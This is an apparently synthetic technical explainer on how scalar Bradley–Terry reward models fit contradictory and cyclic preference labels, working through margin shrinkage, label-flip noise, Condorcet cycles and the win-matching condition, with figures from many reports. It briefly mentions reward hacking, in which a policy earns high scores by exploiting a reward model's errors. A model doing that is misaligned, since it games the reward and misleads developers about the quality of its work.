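# What scalar reward models learn from cyclic and contradictory preference labels

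## How a scalar reward model is fitted, and the ways labels can conflict

A scalar reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, meant to be higher for responses people prefer more. AI developers build such models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards.

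The judgements in the second step often conflict. Two people may pick different winners from the same pair of responses, or the labels on three responses may form a loop, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores can express a split between two responses as a probability, but they cannot express the loop, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A developer can still fit scores to such labels, which raises the question of what those scores mean.

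### From a comparison to a score

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that developers collect comparisons because people often make them more easily and reliably than numerical ratings. Annotators may have more than two options. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early Claude work, which has no tie, so annotators must favor one response. Almost everyone then discards this detail and keeps only which response won, so slight and strong preferences enter training as the same label. Meta's Llama 2 team did include preference strength in the loss, but the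 Llama 3 team dropped the term after its benefit shrank with scale.

A developer builds the reward model by adding a small linear layer, the score head, to an existing language model. The score head turns the language model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the response into one number, written r(A) for response A.

Scores and labels are different kinds of thing, and the developer needs an assumption to connect them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the two strengths combined. With strengths written as exp(r), the formula becomes:

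P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that people prefer A, a margin of 1 to 73%, and a margin of 2 to 88%. Conversely, if people prefer A with probability p, the margin that reproduces p exactly is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 75% preference, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.10.

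Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The slope of the loss matters more for what follows than its value, because the slope determines how strongly each label pushes the margin in its own direction. The strength of this push is 1 − σ(m), the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. It is 0.12 for a pair that the model already orders correctly by 2 points and 0.88 for a pair that it orders wrongly by 2 points. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that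 using the model doesn't require believing that human values are scalar or logistic. The text recommends the model for its simple loss and treats it as a local approximation.

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores in a pair. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. Because each comparison stays within one prompt, the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the fit to any label. Raw scores can therefore look odd. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on training an open language model, gives scores from one reward model on several public datasets. The chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of short dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged −4.23, while the rejected responses in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. These averages don't show which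 dataset has the better responses. The margins within each dataset are informative, and the chosen responses led by an average of about 4.2 points in HH-RLHF and 5.0 in Arena Human Preference.

### Where scalar reward models stand in current practice

Lambert (November 2026 edition) still describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the tool used for most preference tuning. Public documentation of pipelines is more limited, but two recent reports give enough detail to check the loss function.

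In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) added a linear score head to a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained it with the Bradley–Terry objective on 82,000 preference pairs. They made one pass through the data because longer training did not help. They used the resulting score directly as the reward in the RLHF stage for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also tried smaller reward models, whose scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality.

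Amazon's Rufus-Air pipeline ends with an RLHF stage that uses an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained this model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using only the Bradley–Terry objective on 26 million curated pairs. Training against its scores raised the policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues nonetheless call the scores unbounded and noisy, and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

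Other developers have switched to generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, explains that they generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The successor to Nemotron-Cascade also made the switch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no scalar reward models at all; the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics. The evidence for switching depends on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

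Switching to a judge that compares responses in pairs does not fully solve the problem of loops, because common RLHF algorithms still need one number per response. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has its judge compare all pairs among 16 sampled responses (120 comparisons per prompt) and then aggregates the results into rewards. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model. The first design could in principle reveal a loop in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but in both designs the loop is lost before the policy is trained on the rewards.

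### Four sources of conflict

Preference labels can conflict in two ways. Contradictory labels rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders. A preference cycle is a loop of labels across at least three responses to the same prompt. The collection method limits which conflicts can occur. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT team had annotators rank 4 to 9 responses together, then split each ranking into its 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, but cycles can arise when annotators judge pairs separately or when a developer combines several people's judgements.

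The simplest cause of conflicting labels is a slip, where an annotator means to choose A but clicks B. If this happens on 5% of labels, even a response that everyone considers far better wins only 95% of its comparisons, and its log-odds of winning level off at about 2.9 however wide the true gap is. Slips rarely recur on the same pair, so after a few more labels the majority will usually favor the intended choice.

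An annotator can also be inconsistent without making that kind of mistake. Suppose an annotator prefers the more accurate response, but chooses the shorter one when the two differ by only one factual error. Response A has four errors and 100 words, B has three errors and 200 words, and C has two errors and 300 words. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C for brevity, but C to A for accuracy. Asking again will produce the same cycle. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) likewise explain intransitive preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. Lambert mentions other causes, including preferences that drift during labelling or depend on how the interface frames the choice. These can lead one person to label the same pair differently on two occasions.

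Labels can also conflict because annotators want different things. One wants a quick answer, another wants the reasoning, and each labels the pair correctly by their own standard. Large datasets are prone to this kind of disagreement. Liu and colleagues, for example, drew their pairs from more than 40 public sources, so the original labels came from people and language models working under quite different instructions. Collecting more labels measures this split more precisely but does not remove it.

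The fourth source is the least intuitive, because every annotator in it is perfectly consistent. Take three annotators with these rankings:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators can each rank A, B and C coherently and still produce majority preferences that form a loop. Suppose annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so that each majority is two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it in elections. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with a single majority label, the training set will contain the loop but no record of the three coherent rankings that produced it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes ordinary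 reward modelling as an aggregation problem, in which the Bradley–Terry loss pools many annotators' comparisons into one reward. Voting theory is therefore a good source of precedents. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness.

A typical training row holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. These fields do not show whether the label was a mistake or a considered minority opinion, although relabelling would change only the mistake.

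### A cycle in the labels and a cycle in the probabilities

Labels can form a loop even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, so a loop in a dataset does not prove the model wrong. Suppose three responses are equally good, so their scores are equal and every preference probability is one half, and each of the three pairs is labeled once. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, six give a consistent ranking and two are loops, one in each direction, so the labels form a loop a quarter of the time. With nine equally good responses there are 84 trios, and on average 21 of them will be loops.

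Differences in quality make chance cycles rarer but do not eliminate them. If the true scores are 1, 0 and −1, one label on each of the three pairs produces a cycle about 13% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model fails when the underlying probabilities form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A each with probability above one half. Collecting more data does not remove such a loop. The annotator who trades accuracy against brevity creates one. The Condorcet example also creates one if a randomly chosen member of the trio labels each comparison, because all three probabilities are then two thirds.

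With one label per pair, the two situations look much alike, because the Condorcet trio yields an observed cycle in a third of cases and three coin tosses yield one in a quarter. The direction of the cycles distinguishes them better. Under the Bradley–Terry model both directions are equally likely, because the score differences around a cycle sum to zero, while the Condorcet trio produces one direction eight times as often as the other. Detecting this difference requires repeated labels. Ten labels on a pair leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points, roughly the gap between one half and two thirds, and a hundred labels reduce it to 5.

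Chance cycles tend to arise among responses of nearly equal quality. When the rating scale has no tie option, annotators have to pick one response, and their choice is close to random. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had rated as similar from one of their datasets, which cut it from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. That should reduce the number of chance cycles, but it also removes the most direct evidence that some responses deserve equal scores.

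Whatever the source of the conflict, minimizing the loss will produce scores that distort annotators' preferences or omit part of them, in three ways. First, reward margins shrink, because opposing labels on a pair push its two scores towards each other. Second, rankings become arbitrary where the labels form a loop, because the top score can go to whichever response happened to appear in the most favourable comparisons. Third, the scores hide disagreement, because a margin of zero can mean either that all the annotators were indifferent or that they were evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

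## Contradictory labels on one pair and the shrinking margin

Shrinking margins are the easiest of these distortions to calculate exactly, because they appear even with only two responses. For a single pair, a short formula gives the fitted margin from how the votes split.

### The best margin for a split vote

Suppose k of n annotators prefer A to B, and write m for the reward margin r(A) − r(B). The total loss on the pair is:

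loss(m) = −k ln σ(m) − (n − k) ln σ(−m).

The slope of this loss is nσ(m) − k, which is zero only where σ(m) = k/n. The best margin is therefore the log-odds of A's share of the votes:

m = ln(k / (n − k)).

With four votes, a 2:2 split gives a margin of 0, so A and B get equal scores. A 3:1 split gives a margin of 1.10, as does any other 75% split. A 4:0 split has no finite margin because the formula divides by zero. In that case, widening the margin always lowers the total loss, from 0.073 at a margin of 4 to 0.001 at a margin of 8, but the loss never reaches zero.

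Something other than the votes has to set the margin of a unanimous pair, such as when the developer stops training or regularization, a loss term that penalizes large values. With a penalty of (λ/2)m², the 4:0 pair settles at a margin of 2.65 for λ = 0.1 and 4.48 for λ = 0.01. The same change in λ moves the 3:1 pair's margin only from 0.97 to 1.08, because the one dissenting vote already limits it.

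Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign of the problem in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. When they trained a reward model only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero. Soft labels prevented this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later proved a similar result for a related loss, which also learns cut-offs between grades such as "slightly better" and "better". If some setting of the model puts every training pair in its correct grade, scaling up all the rewards and cut-offs always lowers the loss. In their runs without a penalty, the rewards did keep growing.

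They also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for comparison and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with an agreed winner. It scored the agreed winner lower in 433 pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A 20-point gap means the model assigned the agreed winner about a two-in-a-billion chance of being preferred.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no finite margin minimizes the loss on any pair taken alone. But the network cannot set each margin separately. It tends to give similar margins to pairs with similar internal representations, so opposite labels on two such pairs act much like opposite labels on a single pair.

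### Contradictory labels as a regularizer

The effect of a contradiction is easiest to see with one label in each direction. Their combined loss is −ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m), and its slope is

σ(m) − σ(−m) = tanh(m/2).

The slope has the same sign as the margin, so training always moves the margin towards zero. The slope is 0.10 at a margin of 0.2, 0.76 at a margin of 2 and 0.995 at a margin of 6. For small margins, the two labels act like a penalty of m²/4. For large ones, the size of the slope levels off at 1. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all of a network's parameters, whereas contradictory labels shrink the margin on the labelled pair and on others that resemble it.

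A 3:1 vote amounts to two unopposed votes for A plus one contradictory pair. At a margin of 1.10, the two unopposed votes push the margin up with a combined gradient of 0.5, and the contradictory pair pushes it down with an equal gradient. "Cleaning" the data by cancelling opposite votes would turn 3:1 into 2:0 and remove the contradictory pair, the only thing keeping the margin finite.

A tie, trained with a target of 0.5, has exactly half the effect of two opposite labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Without ties, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a cross-entropy loss of 6.48 on held-out pairs, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every response equally. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60. RewardBench accuracy changed much less, from 83.2% to 84.9%, so the ties mainly corrected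 the size of the margins. When every training pair was a tie, which is the 2:2 case applied to a whole dataset, the loss settled at 0.693 (ln 2) and accuracy fell to 49%.

### What random flips do

Random errors shrink margins in a predictable way. Suppose a share p of people prefer A, and each label then flips with probability ε. A wins the comparison if an annotator prefers A and the label survives, or if an annotator prefers B and the label flips. The observed probability is therefore:

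p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). As long as ε is below one half, the response that most people prefer still wins most comparisons, but its lead shrinks. At ε = ½ every pair looks like a coin toss, and beyond that the order reverses. With 20% flips, the best margins change as follows:

| True preference for A | Best margin without flips | Preference in the flipped labels | Best margin with flips |
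|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

Wide margins shrink the most. A 60% preference keeps more than half of its margin, while a 99% preference keeps less than a third. No margin can exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

This uneven compression can also make the cycle sum nonzero. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 0 and −2, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. After 20% flips, the log-odds are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 1.32 for A over C. The first two add up to 1.97, so the cycle sum is 0.65 instead of zero. The majority preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

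Some noise does not have this effect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less reliable annotators by dividing every true margin by a temperature T. Doubling T halves all the margins, so annotators who were right 90% of the time are right 75% of the time. The scores keep their proportions, and the cycle sum stays at zero. A flip rate of about 19% also turns 90% into 75%, but flips affect clearer cases more because they represent annotators who sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the answer is. A 99% preference becomes 81% with the flips and 91% at the higher temperature, which represents annotators who struggle with close calls.

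Error rates may also differ between pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own ε in the flip formula. When error rates vary this way, the fitted model is no longer guaranteed to preserve the correct order. If annotators mislabel one kind of pair 70% of the time, the model will rank those pairs backwards, even if the average error rate across the dataset is low.

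### Separate votes, soft labels and majority labels

A developer who has several votes on a pair must decide how to present them to the model. With the earlier 3:1 split, the developer can make each vote its own training example, so that A is the chosen response in three examples and B in one. A soft label replaces the four examples with one whose target is 0.75. A majority label also leaves one example, but it only marks A as the winner.

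For a single pair, separate votes and soft labels lead to the same margin, because the soft-label loss is the separate-vote loss divided by the number of votes, n, and dividing by a constant does not move the minimum. Across a whole dataset, the two can give different results when the model cannot fit every pair exactly. A pair with 20 separate votes counts 20 times as much as a pair with one, while soft labels count both pairs equally unless the developer multiplies each loss by its number of votes.

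A majority label treats 3:1 as 4:0. It would also treat 51:49 as 100:0, even though the best margin for that split is only 0.04. If the network pools many similar pairs, the distortion is milder but doesn't go away. Suppose 75% of people prefer A-like responses and three of them vote on each pair. The majority then favors the A-like response in 84% of pairs, so the best margin rises from 1.10 to 1.69. More votes per pair increase the distortion, because the majority favors the A-like response in a larger share of pairs while the underlying preference stays at 75%.

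In theory, separate votes and soft labels are equivalent on average. Liu and colleagues proved that any labels whose average equals the true preference probability have the same expected loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the corresponding result for labels sampled from annotators' votes. Sampling leaves the average gradient unchanged but adds variance, especially where annotators disagree most.

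The experiments in these two papers seem to support different conclusions. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the annotator population and trained smaller models on either its exact preference probabilities or a single binary label drawn for each pair. Training on the exact probabilities gave higher RewardBench accuracy, 81.9% against 76.7% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.0% against 82.4% for the Gemma model. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the gap was at most about half a point.

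Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found no such advantage for soft labels on small photographs that many people had classified. With the full vote distributions, sampled labels and soft labels had nearly the same loss (0.505 and 0.510). With only five votes per image, cycling through the individual votes gave a slightly lower loss than using the soft label (0.565 against 0.586).

The likely explanation is how long each label stayed in place. Liu and colleagues drew one binary label per pair and kept it, which discards most of the information in the probability. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept all the votes and presented a different one on each pass through the data. When they held a sampled label fixed for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. Training needs to include the minority votes, which majority labels remove. In the same experiments, training on majority labels gave a loss of 0.728 and nearly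 four times the calibration error of soft labels, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

### When a smaller margin is correct

If annotators split 3:1 because they want different things, 1.10 is the right margin. It corresponds to a 75% probability that the next annotator from the same population will pick A, and a wider margin would be overconfident. In this case, shrinking the margin calibrates the model, meaning that its probabilities match how often people choose each response.

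If the dissenting votes are mistakes, the same margin understates how strongly people prefer A. The votes alone don't show whether they are mistakes, since a 77% share could come from a real 77% preference or from a 95% preference with 20% of the labels flipped. A developer who knew the flip rate could reverse the formula, p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and recover the 95%. But applying this correction to a real 77% preference would inflate the margin from 1.21 to 2.94.

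Shrinkage does more harm when the error rate varies across a dataset. If careful annotators label coding prompts and careless ones label medical prompts, a 95% preference may get a margin of 2.94 in the first group and 1.21 in the second. The model cannot distinguish this gap from a real difference in preference strength.

Even uniform flips do damage when data are limited. A flip rate of ε multiplies the better response's lead by 1 − 2ε but does not shrink the sampling error to match. Detecting a small lead then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free label. Consistent with this analysis, the scaling trend from the clean data persisted with a slightly looser fit,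 and the paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise only when there are more comparisons.

### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests the flip formula most directly. Wu trained two Bradley–Terry reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, then tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. In a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halved at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

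Accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then dropped to chance at 50%. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since flips below one half shrink margins without changing the order. The Gemma figure is harder to explain, because under the formula 25% flips should at least halve every fitted margin. Either one pass through the data left Gemma's margins short of their optimum, or the fitted curve is imprecise between 30% and 50% flips, where Wu trained no models.

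Some rankings also changed even though accuracy stayed stable. Wu found that the model trained with 10% of labels flipped ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. Accuracy barely moved because many of the changes cancelled out, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

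Wu also found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is puzzling because, under the loss, a wrong label produces the largest gradient on a pair that the model has already separated widely. Wu argues that small-margin pairs supply most of the learning signal, but that holds only when the labels are correct. The finding needs replication before anyone bases a data-cleaning rule on it.

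Afsharrad and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate preferences on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They used their own graded loss for this test, so the results are not for a Bradley–Terry model. They also did not flip labels. They replaced a share of them with a random draw from the seven levels, which lands on the correct side as often as on the wrong one. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response, replacing a share c of the labels changes the preference probabilities as much as flipping c/2 of them:

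| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RM-Bench is a second benchmark of response pairs. The model still ranked 72% of RewardBench pairs correctly when three quarters of its labels were random, which is equivalent to flipping 37.5% of them. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because all the runs used a single random seed. In a companion test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which changes the strength of a preference but never reverses it. RewardBench accuracy in those runs ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, with no steady decline as the share of shifted labels rose to 100%. The drop to 0.804 when 25% of labels were replaced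 with random ones is therefore barely outside that range.

*PaTaRM* (2025) also reports that a Bradley–Terry model loses RewardBench accuracy steadily when 10% and 20% of labels are flipped, and falls to chance at 50%. The paper attributes the collapse to the scalar objective, which has to fit contradictory labels. But in its control experiment, a generative judge that compares two responses directly, without scoring them, fell from 81% to 50% under the same conditions, which suggests that the scalar objective is not the cause. Labels with 50% random flips contain no information about which response is better, so any model that still performs well after training on them must be relying on what it learned earlier.

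Errors that follow a pattern do much more harm than random ones. Xu and colleagues wrote a rule that flipped labels according to features of the responses, such as their length. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself and treats β times the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. On HH_Golden, a dataset with wide gaps between chosen and rejected responses, the accuracy of these implicit rewards fell from 98.9% without flips to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

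Random flips at those rates would leave every majority preference intact. The observed figures are close to what a model would score if it had learned the flipping rule along with the real preferences. Such a model would get the affected test pairs wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy would be about 79% at a 20% flip rate and 60% at 40%, assuming the rule applies to the same share of test pairs. With more data of the same kind, it would only learn the rule more thoroughly.

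Xu and colleagues also trained a version that builds the flip formula into the loss and uses a separate component to estimate each pair's flip probability from response length. Its accuracy on HH_Golden stayed above 98% at every flip rate. However, the simulated errors depended partly on length, and a developer working with real annotators would first have to find out what the annotators' errors depend on.

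## What scores the fit gives to a preference cycle

For a single pair of responses, the margin between their scores can be set to match any divided vote. Three responses have three margins, but any two determine the third, so the scores fitted to a preference cycle are a compromise that can't match all three votes. A little algebra gives the exact compromise that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss.

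### Margins around a loop add to zero

Going from A to B to C and back to A, the margins are:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels. The same happens in a loop of any length. If the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the preferences exactly, every margin equals the log-odds for its pair, and the log-odds must cancel too. Their total is the cycle sum. With p(A, B) for the probability that people prefer A to B, and L(p) for the log-odds of p:

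cycle sum = L(p(A, B)) + L(p(B, C)) + L(p(C, A)).

Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The odds are 3 to 1 on both links, so the cycle sum is zero, and an exact fit is possible, only if the odds for A over C are 9 to 1, or 90%. In the Condorcet trio from the first section, every link has odds of 2 to 1 in the same direction, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

Conversely, if people have compared every pair and every loop of three has a zero cycle sum, some set of scores reproduces every probability. One such set gives response C a score of 0 and every other response its log-odds of beating C. Because the cycle sums are zero, the log-odds of X over Y equal those of X over C plus those of C over Y, which is r(X) − r(Y). When some pairs are missing, checking trios is not enough. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008)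 gives an example with an inconsistent loop of six items in which every available trio is consistent.

The cycle sum can be nonzero even when the majority preferences form no loop. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But odds of 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C imply odds of 13.5 for A over C, or 93%, and only 60% prefer A to C. The cycle sum is ln 9, or 2.20, slightly more than in the Condorcet trio. No set of scores can reproduce these probabilities, although many sets rank the three responses in the majority order.

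### When a ranking can match every majority

Getting the order right is a much weaker requirement than getting the probabilities right. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) define a reward model as capturing a set of preferences if r(A) > r(B) whenever a majority prefers A to B. They prove that such a reward model exists if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. The theorem assumes that no pair splits exactly evenly, which an odd number of annotators guarantees.

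We already know that no scores can match every preference in a cycle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can construct scores that match every preference. Some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until a response came up twice, which would be a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the top score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, using a lower score each time.

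To check for cycles, it is also enough to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three when C beats A, and A, C and D form one when A beats C.

How often should one expect a Condorcet cycle? Liu and colleagues assume that each of m annotators independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses, with every ranking equally likely. For three or more annotators and three or more responses, they prove that

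P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They do not give values for the constants, so the bound alone is no guide to the 4 or 16 responses that a developer might sample for a prompt.

For three annotators who rank responses at random, a rough calculation gives a lower bound on the chance of a cycle. Each annotator can rank three responses in 6 ways, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of these (1 in 18) produce a cycle. If n responses are divided into separate trios, the rankings within each trio are independent of the others, so the chance that no trio has a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of trios. Sixteen responses contain five separate trios, so the chance of a cycle is at least about 25%. For 100 responses, it is at least about 85%. The true probabilities are higher because this calculation ignores overlapping trios.

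Random rankings are an unrealistic model of annotators. Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay between fixed limits, the same bound holds, with constants that depend on those limits and on m.

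They conclude from this that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. That seems too strong. Under the Luce model with weights λ, a randomly chosen annotator prefers i to j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population therefore has a zero cycle sum around every loop. The cycles in the theorem come from the small size of the panel, like the chance cycles in the first section. If the weights differ, these cycles disappear as more annotators compare the same responses. A reward model that disagreed with such a panel could still be right about the population.

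They also generated populations by drawing random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations had a Condorcet cycle. That figure depends on treating all mixtures of rankings as equally likely, and nobody has shown that real populations of annotators are distributed this way.

The existence theorem also doesn't establish whether training finds a matching order when one exists. In the 60/60/90 example, one exists, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't find it.

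### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take one prompt, and suppose the data contain n(i, j) comparisons between responses i and j, of which i wins a share p(i, j). For a single pair, the slope of the loss was the predicted number of wins minus the observed number. A response that appears in several pairs collects one such term from each, so the slope of the total loss with respect to r(i) is:

Σⱼ n(i, j) [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i, j)].

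At the minimum this is zero for every response, which gives the win-matching condition:

Σⱼ n(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σⱼ n(i, j) p(i, j).

The left side is response i's expected number of wins under the model, and the right side is its actual number of wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the condition to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Because the loss is convex, any scores that satisfy the condition minimize the loss, and they are unique up to an added constant if a chain of comparisons links all the responses.

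For a given schedule of comparisons, the labels therefore affect the scores only through each response's total number of wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. If three labels form a loop, A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all three still leaves each response with one win from the loop, so the fitted scores do not change.

If every link in the symmetric cycle is at 2/3 and annotators compare the pairs equally often, each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one of the other responses and 1/3 with the other, which averages to one half. Equal scores predict this same average, so the fitted model gives A, B and C the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, although two thirds of people agree on each.

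With equal scores, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The best possible predictor would predict 2/3 on every link and have a loss of 0.637, so equal scores give an excess loss of 0.057 nats. This excess grows with the strength of the links. It is 0.37 nats at 90% and reaches 0.693 when everyone agrees on each link, because a perfect predictor would then have no loss.

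The training loss is 0.693 in all these cases, and it would also be 0.693 if annotators tossed coins. A developer who looks only at the scores and the loss cannot distinguish a unanimous three-way loop from complete indifference. Calculating the excess loss requires estimating the true preference probabilities, which takes repeated labels on the same pairs.

Fitting the unanimous loop also gives finite scores, whereas fitting a single unanimous pair increases its margin without limit. The scores diverge only if some group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. In a loop, every response loses to another, so the labels keep the scores finite, much as contradictory labels do for a single pair.

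### A cycle with one strong link

Real cycles are unlikely to be symmetric. Suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often, and A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The majority preferences still form a cycle, but the preference for A over B is much stronger than the other two. Each response's win rates against the other two add up to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 for A, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for C and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for B.

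Because A is as far above 1.0 as B is below it, the scores take the form x, 0 and −x for A, C and B. Win-matching for A requires

σ(2x) + σ(x) = 1.3,

and the solution is x ≈ 0.417. The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction | Log-odds | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| B over C | 60% | 40% | 0.41 | −0.42 |
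| C over A | 60% | 40% | 0.41 | −0.42 |

The model ranks A first, C second and B third. It reverses two of the three majority preferences and cuts the margin between A and B from 2.20 to 0.83. The excess loss is 0.095 nats per comparison.

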